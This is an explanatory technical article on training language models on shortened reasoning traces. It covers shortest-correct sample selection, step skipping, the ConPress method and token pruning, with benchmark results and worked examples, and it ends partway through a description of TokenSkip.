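# Supervised fine-tuning on shortened reasoning traces

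## Reasoning traces and the case for training on shorter ones

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. In models such as DeepSeek-R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*), traces often run to thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Supervised fine-tuning on shortened traces is one way to reduce this length. A developer collects traces, shortens them, and trains a model to imitate the shortened versions, hoping that it will write less and still answer correctly.

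### What the length costs

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes a pass through the whole network, so waiting time grows at least in proportion to the length of the trace. In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) timed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a single consumer graphics card. It took 6.0 seconds for traces averaging 213 tokens and 16.4 seconds for traces averaging 503, or about 30 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a trace of 10,000 tokens takes five minutes. Memory use also rises, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token.

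Customers of commercial models pay for the trace as well. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, an answer usually takes between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI bills these tokens as output, although customers never see them, and they take up room in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 300 reasoning tokens cost 1.5 cents and 20,000 cost a dollar.

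Some of this length looks like waste. In *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used 30 tokens on an elementary-school problem, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, used 1,248. They also annotated a QwQ-32B trace about bolts of fibre. The model spent 138 tokens restating the question, found the answer, and then checked for another interpretation, a trick and a misreading, without changing its answer.

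But traces also lengthen as problems get harder. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), traces from a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic and 18,734 on graduate-level science questions, or very roughly 400 and 4,700 tokens. Nobody can tell from length alone how much of the extra text was useful.

### Short traces and long traces

*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) formally distinguishes short traces from long ones, representing a trace as a sequence of steps $n_1, \dots, n_k$. In a short trace, $k$ stays under a small bound, each step leads only to the next one, and no step occurs twice. In a long trace, the bound is far larger, several continuations may branch off from one step, and the model may return to an earlier step to check or redo it.

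In practice, a short trace is a plain worked solution of a few hundred tokens. A long trace also includes checking, backtracking and abandoned attempts. Many of its steps are verification steps, which reconsider an earlier result and derive nothing new unless they find an error. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared one training set of each type. Reflective or self-correcting steps, the kind that begin with "wait" or "let me check", made up 0.57% of steps in the short traces and 30.2% in the long ones. A method that works well on short traces has therefore barely been tested on the kind of text that makes long traces long.

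### Training on traces

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on chosen examples. Here each example has a question $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $a$. Join the trace and the answer into one sequence of tokens, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood of that sequence given the question, summed over the training set $D$:

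$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,r,a)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token given the question and the earlier tokens of the example. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The question's tokens add nothing.

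The formula gives every token the same weight, regardless of whether it matters to the solution, so a "hmm" counts as much as the number that settles the problem. During training, the context $y_{<t}$ comes from the example, whereas at test time the model continues from its own output. Shortening a trace therefore changes both the tokens the model must predict and the context it predicts them from.

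In distillation, one model (the teacher) writes the raw traces, meaning traces before any shortening, and another (the student) trains on them. DeepSeek fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. Imitating traces can pass on a good deal of skill, but it can also pass on the teacher's wordiness.

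In self-training, a model trains on filtered samples of its own output instead of a separate teacher's. *STaR* (2022) introduced a version of this for reasoning. The model attempts many problems, and the developer keeps the traces that reach the right answer. For each failed problem, the model is given the correct answer and writes a justification for it. The developer fine-tunes the model on both kinds of trace, then starts the next round from the improved model. The model must solve some problems at the start for this to work. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

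Shortening adds a third role, the compressor, which is the model that shortens the traces. Griot and colleagues use a separate model for each role. Their teacher answers each question, trying again if the answer is wrong, and they keep only the correct traces. The compressor then rewrites each trace, and the student trains on the rewritten trace with the original final answer. In other set-ups, one model fills two or all three roles.

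Training text is on-policy when the student would produce it, and off-policy when it comes from another model or from editing. If a program removes parts of a trace the student wrote, the result is off-policy, because the student would not have written it that way.

Prompting a model to be brief does not change its parameters and often has little effect. When Xia and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cut its reasoning by half, its traces on competition mathematics kept 94% of their length. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty does change the parameters, but it uses a reward that favours correct and short answers among those the model writes itself, rather than giving the model text to imitate.

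### One problem, shortened four ways

Xia and colleagues illustrate their method with a small word problem. Deanna is 26. Marcus is five years younger than Deanna, and he is half Leo's age. How old is Leo? Here is an invented trace for it, with the habits of a reasoning model:

> Okay, let me work through this problem. Deanna is 26. Marcus is five years younger, so he is 26 − 5 = 21. Wait, let me check that: 21 + 5 = 26, so that is right. Marcus is half Leo's age, so maybe Leo is 21 / 2 = 10.5. No, that makes Leo younger than Marcus, and Leo has to be older. Leo's age is twice Marcus's age, so Leo is 2 × 21 = 42. Let me double-check: half of 42 is 21, and 21 is five less than 26. Good, everything fits, so Leo is 42.

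This trace is 122 tokens long if each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark counts as one token, which is roughly how real tokenizers work. The table shows how each family of methods might shorten it. The retained ratio is the length of the shortened trace divided by the length of the raw one, so 0.3 means the trace is 70% shorter.

| Method | Resulting trace | Tokens | Retained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
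| Shortest-correct selection | Okay, Deanna is 26, so Marcus is 26 − 5 = 21. He is half Leo's age, so Leo is twice that: 2 × 21 = 42. Check: half of 42 is 21. Yes, 42. | 45 | 0.37 |
| Token pruning | Deanna 26. Marcus five younger 26 − 5 = 21. check 21 + 5 = 26. Marcus half Leo's age 21 / 2 = 10.5. No Leo younger Marcus older. Leo's age twice Marcus's 2 × 21 = 42. half 42 21, 21 five less 26. Leo 42. | 57 | 0.47 |
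| Step pruning | Deanna is 26. Marcus is five years younger, so he is 26 − 5 = 21. Leo's age is twice Marcus's age, so Leo is 2 × 21 = 42. | 35 | 0.29 |
| Trace rewriting | Marcus: 26 − 5 = 21. Leo: 2 × 21 = 42. | 16 | 0.13 |

Shortest-correct selection means sampling several traces for the same problem and training on the shortest one that reaches the right answer. The selected trace is the model's own unedited output, and in this case it still includes a check.

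Token pruning deletes individual tokens according to an importance score. This removes the filler but leaves a shortened version of the mistaken reasoning that leads to 10.5, because the numbers in it score as high as any others.

Step pruning deletes whole sentences or steps and leaves the rest as written. Here it removed the failed attempt, but it also removed the statement that Marcus is half Leo's age, which was in the same sentence. The reader now has to go back to the question to see where "twice" comes from.

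Trace rewriting has a model compose a new, shorter version. Here the arithmetic survived and the reasons for it did not.

The ratios in the table do not rank the methods, because a developer can set most methods to cut more or less. But the ratios are not far from those used in practice. Xia and colleagues pruned tokens to ratios between 0.5 and 1, and *Compress-Distill* rewrote traces to between 0.09 and 0.21 of their original length in characters.

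### Measuring the saving

The retained ratio describes the training data, but a developer pays for the text that the trained model writes afterwards. The useful figure for this cost is the inference token ratio, which is the number of tokens the fine-tuned model writes at test time divided by the number a reference model writes on the same questions. The reference may be the same model trained on raw traces, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, or the same model without fine-tuning, as in those of Xia and colleagues. The two references can give quite different ratios, because training on raw traces may itself make a model wordier.

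Lyu and colleagues compute the ratios as

$$\text{retained ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i^{\text{short}}}{L_i^{\text{raw}}}, \qquad \text{inference token ratio} = \frac{\sum_i T_i^{\text{short}}}{\sum_i T_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of training trace $i$ and $T_i$ is the number of tokens written for test question $i$, answer included. The left-hand formula averages over ratios and the right-hand one divides totals, which makes a difference when lengths vary a lot. Suppose a data set has one trace of 100 tokens, cut to 90, and one of 10,000, cut to 1,000. The average of the ratios is 0.5. The ratio of the totals is 0.11. Even with consistent arithmetic a low retained ratio does not guarantee an equally low inference token ratio, and for students of long traces Lyu and colleagues found that it did not deliver one.

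Accuracy figures in this field come mostly from four benchmarks. GSM8K has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems like the one about Leo. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 86.2% of the test problems before any fine-tuning. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems from a larger collection, and the same model solved 48.6% of them. AIME is an invitational exam for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year across its two versions, so one problem changes a score by more than three points. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

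The difficulty of these benchmarks depends on the model being tested. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on AIME, so a large reasoning model could already solve nearly all of MATH-500 in early 2025. MATH-500 can still be difficult for a student model with a few billion parameters.

### The argument

The case for training on shortened traces needs four things to be true:

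1. Traces contain text that the model can do without.
2. A procedure can find that text and leave the needed text in place.
3. A model that trains on the shortened traces learns to reason in the short form.
4. The first three claims hold on hard problems as well as on easy ones.

There is decent initial evidence that reasoning traces contain removable text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often goes through several rounds of checking after reaching the correct answer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares traces that one model wrote for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, taking the answer with the shortest trace gave average accuracies 2.2 to 15.7 points higher than taking one at random. This comparison is weaker evidence for shortening traces than it looks, because a trace may be short when the model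 happened to find a good route early, and cutting a long trace to the same length would not reproduce that advantage.

Identifying the removable text in a reasoning trace is difficult. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody has a good measure of how much an intermediate token contributes to the final answer. Shortening procedures therefore rely on stand-ins such as importance scores, another model's judgement, or length.

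The fine-tuning loss only measures how well a model imitates the shortened examples. The model could learn to write clipped sentences without learning to reason correctly from one to the next. It could also revert to its previous behavior on unfamiliar problems, since training never made it continue from its own mistakes.

Hard problems tend to be underrepresented in the training data because the usual filter keeps only traces with correct answers. In *Compress-Distill*, the teacher scored 99.0% on the easy arithmetic set and 68.2% on GPQA Diamond, so the hard set lost a far larger share of its questions before any shortening began.

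A drop in accuracy after fine-tuning does not by itself show which of the four claims failed. The procedure may have cut something necessary, or it may have cut only unnecessary text and the student still could not learn from the shortened traces. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that hold some factors fixed, such as the length of the training text.

### Three meanings of "redundant"

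Most descriptions of these methods assume that part of a trace is redundant. "Redundant" can refer to three properties, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence of another.

Text may be redundant to a reader who has the whole trace. In the finished solution about Leo, the detour through 10.5 is useless to such a reader because the right value appears shortly afterwards. Someone reading a finished solution can also follow it with a lot of text missing. When Xia and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a token-pruned trace of the same problem, the model restored the full sentences. Compressors also work from the whole trace. LLMLingua-2, the scoring model that Xia and colleagues used, rates each token using the text before and after it.

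Being redundant to the model that writes the trace from left to right is a much stronger condition than being redundant to a reader who has the finished trace. When the model tries 21 / 2, it has not yet written the sentence that exposes the error. It also has to do a check to learn that nothing is wrong, even if the check seems wasted in hindsight. The network does a limited amount of computation per token, so leaving out an intermediate result forces it to do more in a single pass. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feng and others in which a model of fixed size cannot compute correct numerical answers beyond a certain limit, but can solve more complex problems with additional reasoning steps. This hardly matters for 26 − 5, but it might in a derivation of several hundred steps.

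Text may also be redundant as teaching material, if a student that trains without it performs as well as one that trains with it. Only an experiment can establish this. Lyu and colleagues delete more and more of the training traces and measure how much can be removed before the student's accuracy falls, a property they call compression tolerance. Reading the traces is a poor guide to the outcome, because repetition that tires a reader may give the student extra practice at the same step. Qu and colleagues also mention a finding by Li and others that the overall structure of a trace is essential for learning, while the content of individual steps, which a person following a proof would need, often contributes little.

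A student model trained on traces without verification steps might do just as well on GSM8K, where its first attempt is usually correct, but still need to write such steps on AIME.

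## Selecting the shortest correct sample

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. Several attempts at one problem therefore differ in wording, route and length, and some of the correct ones are much shorter than average. Shortest-correct selection trains the model to write more like those. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample $N$ traces for each training problem.
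2. Compare each final answer with the known one and discard the traces that got it wrong.
3. Keep the shortest remaining trace. If none remains, drop the problem.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept traces.

Every training trace is an unedited sample from the model itself, so all the traces are on-policy. The method differs from STaR mainly in step 3, since STaR keeps correct traces regardless of length.

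Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the method on five small open models. They first sampled 16 traces for each GSM8K training question to check that short correct traces exist. Even for DeepSeekMath-7B, the tersest of the five, 8.4% of correct traces were less than half as long as the model's average correct trace for the same question.

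Sampling takes up nearly all of the computing time. With Llama-3.2-3B on one data-centre GPU, drawing 16 traces for every GSM8K training question took an hour, while fine-tuning took under two and a half minutes.

Step 3 selects traces separately for each problem because taking the shortest traces from the whole pool favours easy problems, whose solutions are short. Munkhbat and colleagues tested whole-pool selection as a variant of their method. The trained models wrote 64% as much as the untuned ones, compared with 71% under per-problem selection, but their relative accuracy (accuracy after training divided by accuracy before) was 96% rather than 99%. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 76% rather than 91%.

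### What extra samples buy

Suppose the lengths of a model's correct traces for some problem follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 200$ tokens and standard deviation $\sigma = 40$. The expected length of the shortest of $N$ correct traces is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\min}] = \mu - \sigma\, e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws $e_N$ is about 1.77, so the shortest trace averages 129 tokens, a retained ratio of 0.65. With 4 draws it averages 159 tokens, and with 64 it averages 106. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the cost and saves another 23 tokens.

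Munkhbat and colleagues measured the same kind of curve on 64 random training questions. The reduction in length grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, so each further cut of the same size requires multiplying the number of samples by about the same factor.

The calculation above assumes that all 16 traces are correct. On a hard problem most of them are wrong, and the developer chooses from the few correct ones. If each attempt is correct with probability $p$, regardless of its length, the problem drops out of the training set with probability $(1-p)^{16}$. The table keeps the same distribution of lengths and varies only $p$.

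| Chance that one attempt is correct | Correct traces expected in 16 | Chance that the problem drops out | Average length of the kept trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0% | 129 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1% | 162 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 36% | 189 |
| 1/64 | 0.25 | 78% | 197 |

If a model solves a problem once in 16 tries on average, there is a 36% chance that none of 16 samples is correct and the problem drops out of the training set. There is a 38% chance that exactly one is correct, and the developer keeps that trace however long it is. The developer has more than one correct trace to choose from in only the remaining 26% of cases. The developer would need about 256 samples to get the 16 correct traces that an easy problem supplies.

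Harder problems have fewer correct samples to choose from, so selection shortens their traces less, and the hardest problems, which have no correct samples, drop out of the training set. The weaker selection is arguably good, because it keeps traces for hard problems from being shortened too much. The missing problems are more worrying, because the model trains on no examples of how long the reasoning for a very hard problem should be. Its behavior on those problems then depends on what it learned from easier ones.

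The MATH collection grades its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. Munkhbat and colleagues' trained models shortened their reasoning most at levels 1 and 2, where they wrote 60% to 80% of the original length. Munkhbat and colleagues conclude that the models adapt their length to the difficulty of the question. That may be so, but some of the pattern was probably in the training data already, since the harder questions had fewer correct samples to choose from.

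### Results on short traces

Three of the five models were general-purpose (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) and two specialised in mathematics (DeepSeekMath-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). Munkhbat and colleagues trained a separate version of each for GSM8K and for MATH, and tested the MATH versions on MATH-500. Before training, the models averaged 242 tokens per GSM8K question and 480 per MATH-500 question, so their traces were already short.

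Plain selection with 16 samples shortened the outputs by only 10% to 13%. Because the reduction grows logarithmically with the number of samples, shortening them much further would have required many more samples, so Munkhbat and colleagues used few-shot conditioning instead. This method puts worked examples in the prompt before the question the model has to answer. Here the examples were eight questions with terse solutions, and the model imitates their style. With eight examples written by people, a single sample was shorter on average than the shortest of 256 samples drawn without examples. The fine-tuning data leaves out the examples, so the model learns to be terse without them and users don't need a longer prompt.

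With few-shot conditioning, a model that imitates very short solutions may never reach the answer to a hard question that needs a long one, and the question then drops out of the training data. To counter this, Munkhbat and colleagues use sample augmentation, which adds the 16 plain samples for each question to the few-shot ones and takes the shortest correct trace from the combined set. When they drew one few-shot sample per question using examples from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, 18% of the final training traces belonged to questions that would otherwise have had none. With 16 few-shot samples the share was 4%, and these traces averaged 1.3 times the default length. Augmentation raised relative accuracy on GSM8K from 96.6% to 99.9% in the one-sample case, but only from 96.6% to 97.0% with 16 samples, where fewer questions had been missing.

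The next table gives averages over the five models. The token ratio is the inference token ratio relative to the untuned model. Both few-shot rows use examples from GPT-4o and include augmentation.

| Training traces | GSM8K relative accuracy | GSM8K token ratio | MATH-500 relative accuracy | MATH-500 token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest of 16 plain samples | 98.8% | 0.87 | 101.7% | 0.90 |
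| One few-shot sample | 99.9% | 0.73 | 101.9% | 0.88 |
| Shortest of 16 few-shot samples | 97.0% | 0.64 | 102.6% | 0.76 |
| Written by people | 83.8% | 0.55 | 75.6% | 0.53 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 97.7% | 0.68 | 90.5% | 0.87 |

The values just above 100% probably do not reflect a real gain. On MATH-500, the standard deviation across the five models was 5 to 7 points for the three self-generated rows.

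The few-shot method with 16 samples also draws twice as many traces per question as plain selection, counting the augmentation samples. When limited to 16 traces in total, it still reached token ratios of 0.67 and 0.80 at about the same accuracy, so the extra sampling explains little of its advantage.

The trained models wrote longer traces than their training data would suggest. Traces in the best-of-16 few-shot set averaged about 52% of the default length, but the models trained on them wrote traces that were 64% of the default length on GSM8K and 76% on MATH-500. Munkhbat and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong answers. The training set contains only correct traces, whereas at test time the model also writes incorrect ones, which tend to be longer and which the user also pays for.

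The last two rows of the table suggest that a model loses less accuracy when it trains on its own text. The traces written by people are a weak test of this because they are also the shortest, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o's traces are a better test. On MATH-500, models trained on them wrote more than models trained on the best few-shot samples (0.87 against 0.76) and still scored 12 points lower in relative accuracy, so shortness cannot explain the gap. On GSM8K, however, the two kinds of data led to about the same accuracy.

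Individual models varied widely around the average. Training on GPT-4o's traces lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 69.8% to 49.2% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 44.4% to 35.8%, but Qwen2.5-3B hardly changed and Gemma-2-2B improved slightly. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started with the highest score, so it may have had the most to lose by imitating another model's style. Text that the student could have written itself may require a smaller change in its behavior.

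### Asking for fewer steps

Sampling relies on the model happening to write a short solution. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, instead asked the model for one. They fine-tuned it on complete solutions, each with an instruction stating how many steps to take. Then they gave it the same training problems and asked for solutions one or two steps shorter. They combined the correct answers that had the requested number of steps with the complete solutions to form a new training set, and repeated the process for five iterations in all.

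A user cannot know in advance how many steps a new problem needs, so after each iteration Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on the same data without the step instruction, and tested that model. Their rule resembles shortest-correct selection, but it counts steps instead of tokens and keeps the complete solution as well as the short one.

The experiments used three synthetic tasks: isolating a variable in equations written with unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns. A program generated the problems and solutions, so every step in the original training data was correct.

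Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters could sometimes skip steps in the algebra task after training only on complete solutions (a cold start). When Liu and colleagues asked for one step fewer, 8% of its answers were correct, and when they asked for two fewer, 3% were. These few successes were enough to start the process, and the share of correct short answers rose above 90% over the iterations. On the other two tasks, the model almost never kept to the lower number of steps, so the researchers used a warm start, adding handmade examples that merged two digits into one addition or left out a pair of turns that cancel.

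The table compares models trained on complete solutions alone with models from the fifth iteration. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of steps in brackets. "Longer" and "longest" refer to problems beyond the range of the training data. In the turning task, for instance, training covered up to 10 turns, the longer problems had 11 to 20, and the longest had 21 to 30.

| Model and task | Same length as training | Longer | Longest |
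|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, algebra | 99.9 → 99.8 (3.2 → 2.4) | 85.9 → 90.7 (4.8 → 4.1) | 7.9 → 8.1 (11.6 → 10.9) |
| Llama 2, addition | 100 → 99.2 (2.9 → 1.5) | 0.1 → 14.0 (3.3 → 1.5) | 0.0 → 4.8 (3.7 → 2.1) |
| Llama 2, turning | 100 → 100 (7.0 → 6.5) | 90.0 → 89.3 (15.8 → 14.9) | 42.0 → 51.8 (19.4 → 19.5) |
| Phi-3-mini, algebra | 99.6 → 99.9 (3.2 → 2.8) | 98.0 → 99.0 (6.2 → 5.6) | 4.1 → 11.1 (10.0 → 8.0) |
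| Phi-3-mini, addition | 99.9 → 99.9 (2.9 → 2.1) | 35.9 → 46.6 (5.0 → 2.3) | 5.4 → 15.0 (5.4 → 2.6) |
| Phi-3-mini, turning | 99.8 → 99.7 (7.0 → 6.1) | 91.5 → 93.7 (15.5 → 14.4) | 62.7 → 73.9 (24.9 → 23.8) |

On problems of familiar length, the models took fewer steps and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. On longer problems, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The individual gains are uncertain because each figure averages three training runs, which sometimes varied widely. For example, Phi-3-mini's 62.7% accuracy on the longest turning problems has a standard deviation of 18 points. Still, the direction is consistent, and training longer on complete solutions did not produce the same gains.

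Keeping the complete solutions in the training data helped. When Liu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on only the short algebra solutions, it took fewer steps on the longer problems but scored 93.7% instead of 99.0% on them, and 7.9% instead of 11.1% on the longest ones. Plain shortest-correct selection also trains only on short traces, so it lacks this safeguard.

The model's own short solutions also seem to have been better training data than the handmade ones. Phi-3-mini, unlike Llama 2, could learn to skip steps in addition from a cold start. After five iterations it reached 25% accuracy on the longest sums, compared with 15% from a warm start.

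The benefit did not carry over to ordinary word problems. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, training on problems whose reference solutions have at most four steps. On test problems within that limit, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.4% and the average number of steps from 4.23 to 4.08. On problems with longer solutions, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.4% and the average number of steps from 6.5 to 5.8. The model may have skipped so few steps because word problems, unlike the synthetic tasks, have no fixed rule for merging two steps.

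### The same rule on long traces

Moonshot AI also used a version of shortest-correct selection, which its 2025 report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 calls shortest rejection sampling. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues use the rule in the first of two training stages. They sampled 8 traces for each of about 13,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct ones. Across seven benchmarks, which include science, code and long documents, average output fell 9%, from 8,295 tokens to 7,536, and accuracy went from 69.9% to 69.7%.

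That is a small saving, and Rakotonirina and colleagues saved slightly more with a much simpler change. They deleted the summary that reasoning models usually write between the trace and the final answer from the fine-tuning examples. This brought the average down to 7,475 tokens, with accuracy at 70.1%.

Their second stage is reinforcement learning with a penalty on text that follows the first correct answer. Selection before this stage made almost no difference to the final model's average length and accuracy, which were 6,344 tokens and 69.0% with selection and 6,303 tokens and 68.8% without it. Rakotonirina and colleagues defend selection with another measure, which counts an answer as correct only if the model stays under a token limit and then averages the results over all limits up to the original model's mean length. Selection raised the final score on this measure from 73.2 to 75.5,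 which suggests that more of the correct answers came early.

In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found even less. They tried shortest-correct selection on three long-trace models as a baseline for their own method. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of one relative to the other. Each pair consisted of the shortest and the longest correct trace for a problem. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with the untuned model as the reference.

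| Model | Shortest correct: token ratio (accuracy change) | Preference pairs: token ratio (accuracy change) | ConPress: token ratio (accuracy change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.94 (+0.2 points) | 0.87 (−0.9) | 0.51 (−0.6) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.01 (+0.6) | 0.69 (−2.3) | 0.66 (0.0) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.00 (−0.1) | 0.68 (+0.8) | 0.60 (−0.2) |

Plain fine-tuning on the shortest correct samples saved no tokens for two of the three models. The results for preference pairs suggest that the samples varied usefully in length, but that these models did not learn brevity by imitating the short ones. One possible reason is that the ordinary fine-tuning loss never compares a short trace with a long one. It only raises the probability of the tokens in the short trace, which were already fairly likely because the model wrote them. The remaining pressure towards brevity may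 be too weak to have a visible effect over thousands of tokens.

Like few-shot conditioning, ConPress keeps the selection rule but changes the sampling to get shorter traces. Deng and colleagues noticed that a reasoning model writes less about each question when one prompt contains several. Adding "1+1=?" after a competition problem cut the trace for that problem to 57% of its usual length in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and to 51% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. An instruction to be concise cut it only to about 75%. The difficulty of the added question made little difference.

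The training set was built from prompts that each contained three questions, and each prompt was sampled eight times. The output was split into one trace per question, traces with wrong answers were discarded, and the shortest correct trace for each question was kept. This left about 8,000 examples, each pairing a single question with its trace. The whole process took 84 GPU hours for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

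Training is essential here because simply asking a model several questions at once greatly lowers its accuracy. With three questions per prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 91.6% to 60.8% on MATH-500. After ConPress training, it scored 92.4% when asked one question at a time and used 55% of the original tokens. Much of the difference presumably comes from filtering out the wrong answers.

The savings were smaller on harder problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's outputs were 40% of their original length on MATH-500 and 66% on the 2025 AIME, where its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, a drop of 2.4 points could be noise. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the same exam fell from 37.9% to 37.5%, but the comparison may have favored the shorter traces. Deng and colleagues cut the model's output off at 16,000 tokens, and the untuned version averaged 10,643, so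 some of the original failures may have been good solutions that reached the limit before they were finished.

They also estimated where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B saved tokens, by finding the first correct answer in each trace. On MATH-500 it saved about 640 tokens before that point and 950 after it, so most of the saving came from cutting checks and repetition at the end. On AIME it saved about 2,300 before and 160 after. The search for the answer had taken up 91% of the original model's AIME trace, which left little to trim afterwards. On hard problems, then, training on shorter samples shortens the search itself, which cutting a trace after its first correct solution cannot do. This is also riskier, because a model that abandons the search may never reach the answer, whereas skipping a final check often doesn't change it.

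### Lucky samples

The filter in step 2 checks only the final answer. A trace can reach the right answer by guessing, by making two mistakes that cancel out, or by skipping the difficult part. Such traces tend to be short, so step 3 is more likely to select them.

Selecting the shortest correct sample can make a rare fault common in the training set. Suppose a model answering four-option questions guesses quickly in one attempt out of eight and otherwise works the problem out at length. One guess in four is right, so lucky guesses make up about 3% of all samples. With 16 samples per question, the chance of at least one lucky guess is $1 - (31/32)^{16}$, or about 40%. Whenever a lucky guess occurs, it is the shortest correct trace, so about 40% of the training set would consist of guesses.

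How much blind guessing contaminates the training data depends heavily on the answer format. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the same habit of guessing would contaminate about 0.2% of problems. Munkhbat and colleagues, Rakotonirina and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, where blind guesses seldom succeed, so their results offer little reassurance about training on multiple-choice questions.

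Models can skip steps in mathematics too. The models that Munkhbat and colleagues fine-tuned to answer with no reasoning still solved 20% of GSM8K and 15% of MATH-500 on average. If a model samples a correct answer with no reasoning, selection will keep it. That may be harmless for a problem the model can solve without reasoning, but the model could learn to skip the reasoning on problems that require it.

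Two solutions in Munkhbat and colleagues' appendix show that a correct answer can follow from an invalid step. The problem was to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The original DeepSeekMath-7B wrote that 3/0 is undefined and found the angle by using the fact that the line to the point is vertical. After training on short samples, the model wrote $\theta = \arctan\frac{3}{0} = \frac{\pi}{2}$, which gives the right answer but is meaningless as written. If both solutions had been candidate training samples, selecting the shortest correct one would have kept the second.

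The other solution supports the opposite conclusion. To simplify $(1+2i)\cdot 6 - 3i$, the original Llama-3.2-3B treated $-3i$ as a real number, "combined" it with 6, subtracted it again from $12i$, and still arrived at the correct $6 + 9i$. The fine-tuned model's shorter solution was sound. A filter that checks only the final answer can accept bad reasoning in a trace of any length, but a longer trace has more steps where errors can go unnoticed.

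Some evidence suggests that short samples are usually not guesses. In *Don't Overthink it*, taking the answer with the shortest trace gave higher accuracy than taking one at random, even with no filter to remove wrong answers. If most short traces had been guesses, accuracy would have fallen. The accuracy of trained models also supports this conclusion. A model that had learned to guess should do badly on problems with free-form answers, but Munkhbat and colleagues' models kept almost all of their accuracy after plain selection.

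Liu and colleagues came closest to checking the reasoning as well as the answer. In the addition task, they scored each step and found that the merged steps became more accurate over the iterations. On GSM8K, they found frequent errors in the intermediate steps of solutions with skipped steps, although overall accuracy had barely changed. The reasoning was reliable on the task with fixed rules, where a program could verify each step, and less reliable on word problems, which are closer to what a developer would train on.

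A direct test would grade every step of the shortest correct traces and of randomly chosen correct traces for the same problems, then train one student on each set. Munkhbat and colleagues already used GPT-4o for a similar check when building one of their few-shot prompts, rejecting candidate examples that contained incorrect logic or only stated the answer. They used it to choose eight examples per benchmark, not to screen the training set. Checking every kept trace this way would take one extra model call per problem, on top of the 16 samples the method already draws.

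## Deleting low-scoring tokens

Token pruning can cut traces to any length, whereas shortest-correct selection is limited to the lengths the model samples. But pruning makes the training text off-policy. Later work of this kind usually uses TokenSkip (Xia et al.) as its baseline.

### How TokenSkip works

One model acts as both teacher and student. The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model write a trace for each training problem.
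2. Discard the traces with wrong answers.
3. Give every token in the remaining traces an importance score.
4. For each trace, draw a ratio γ at random from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and delete the lowest-scoring tokens until about a share γ is left.
5. Fine-tune the model on examples that contain the question, the ratio, the pruned trace and the unchanged answer.

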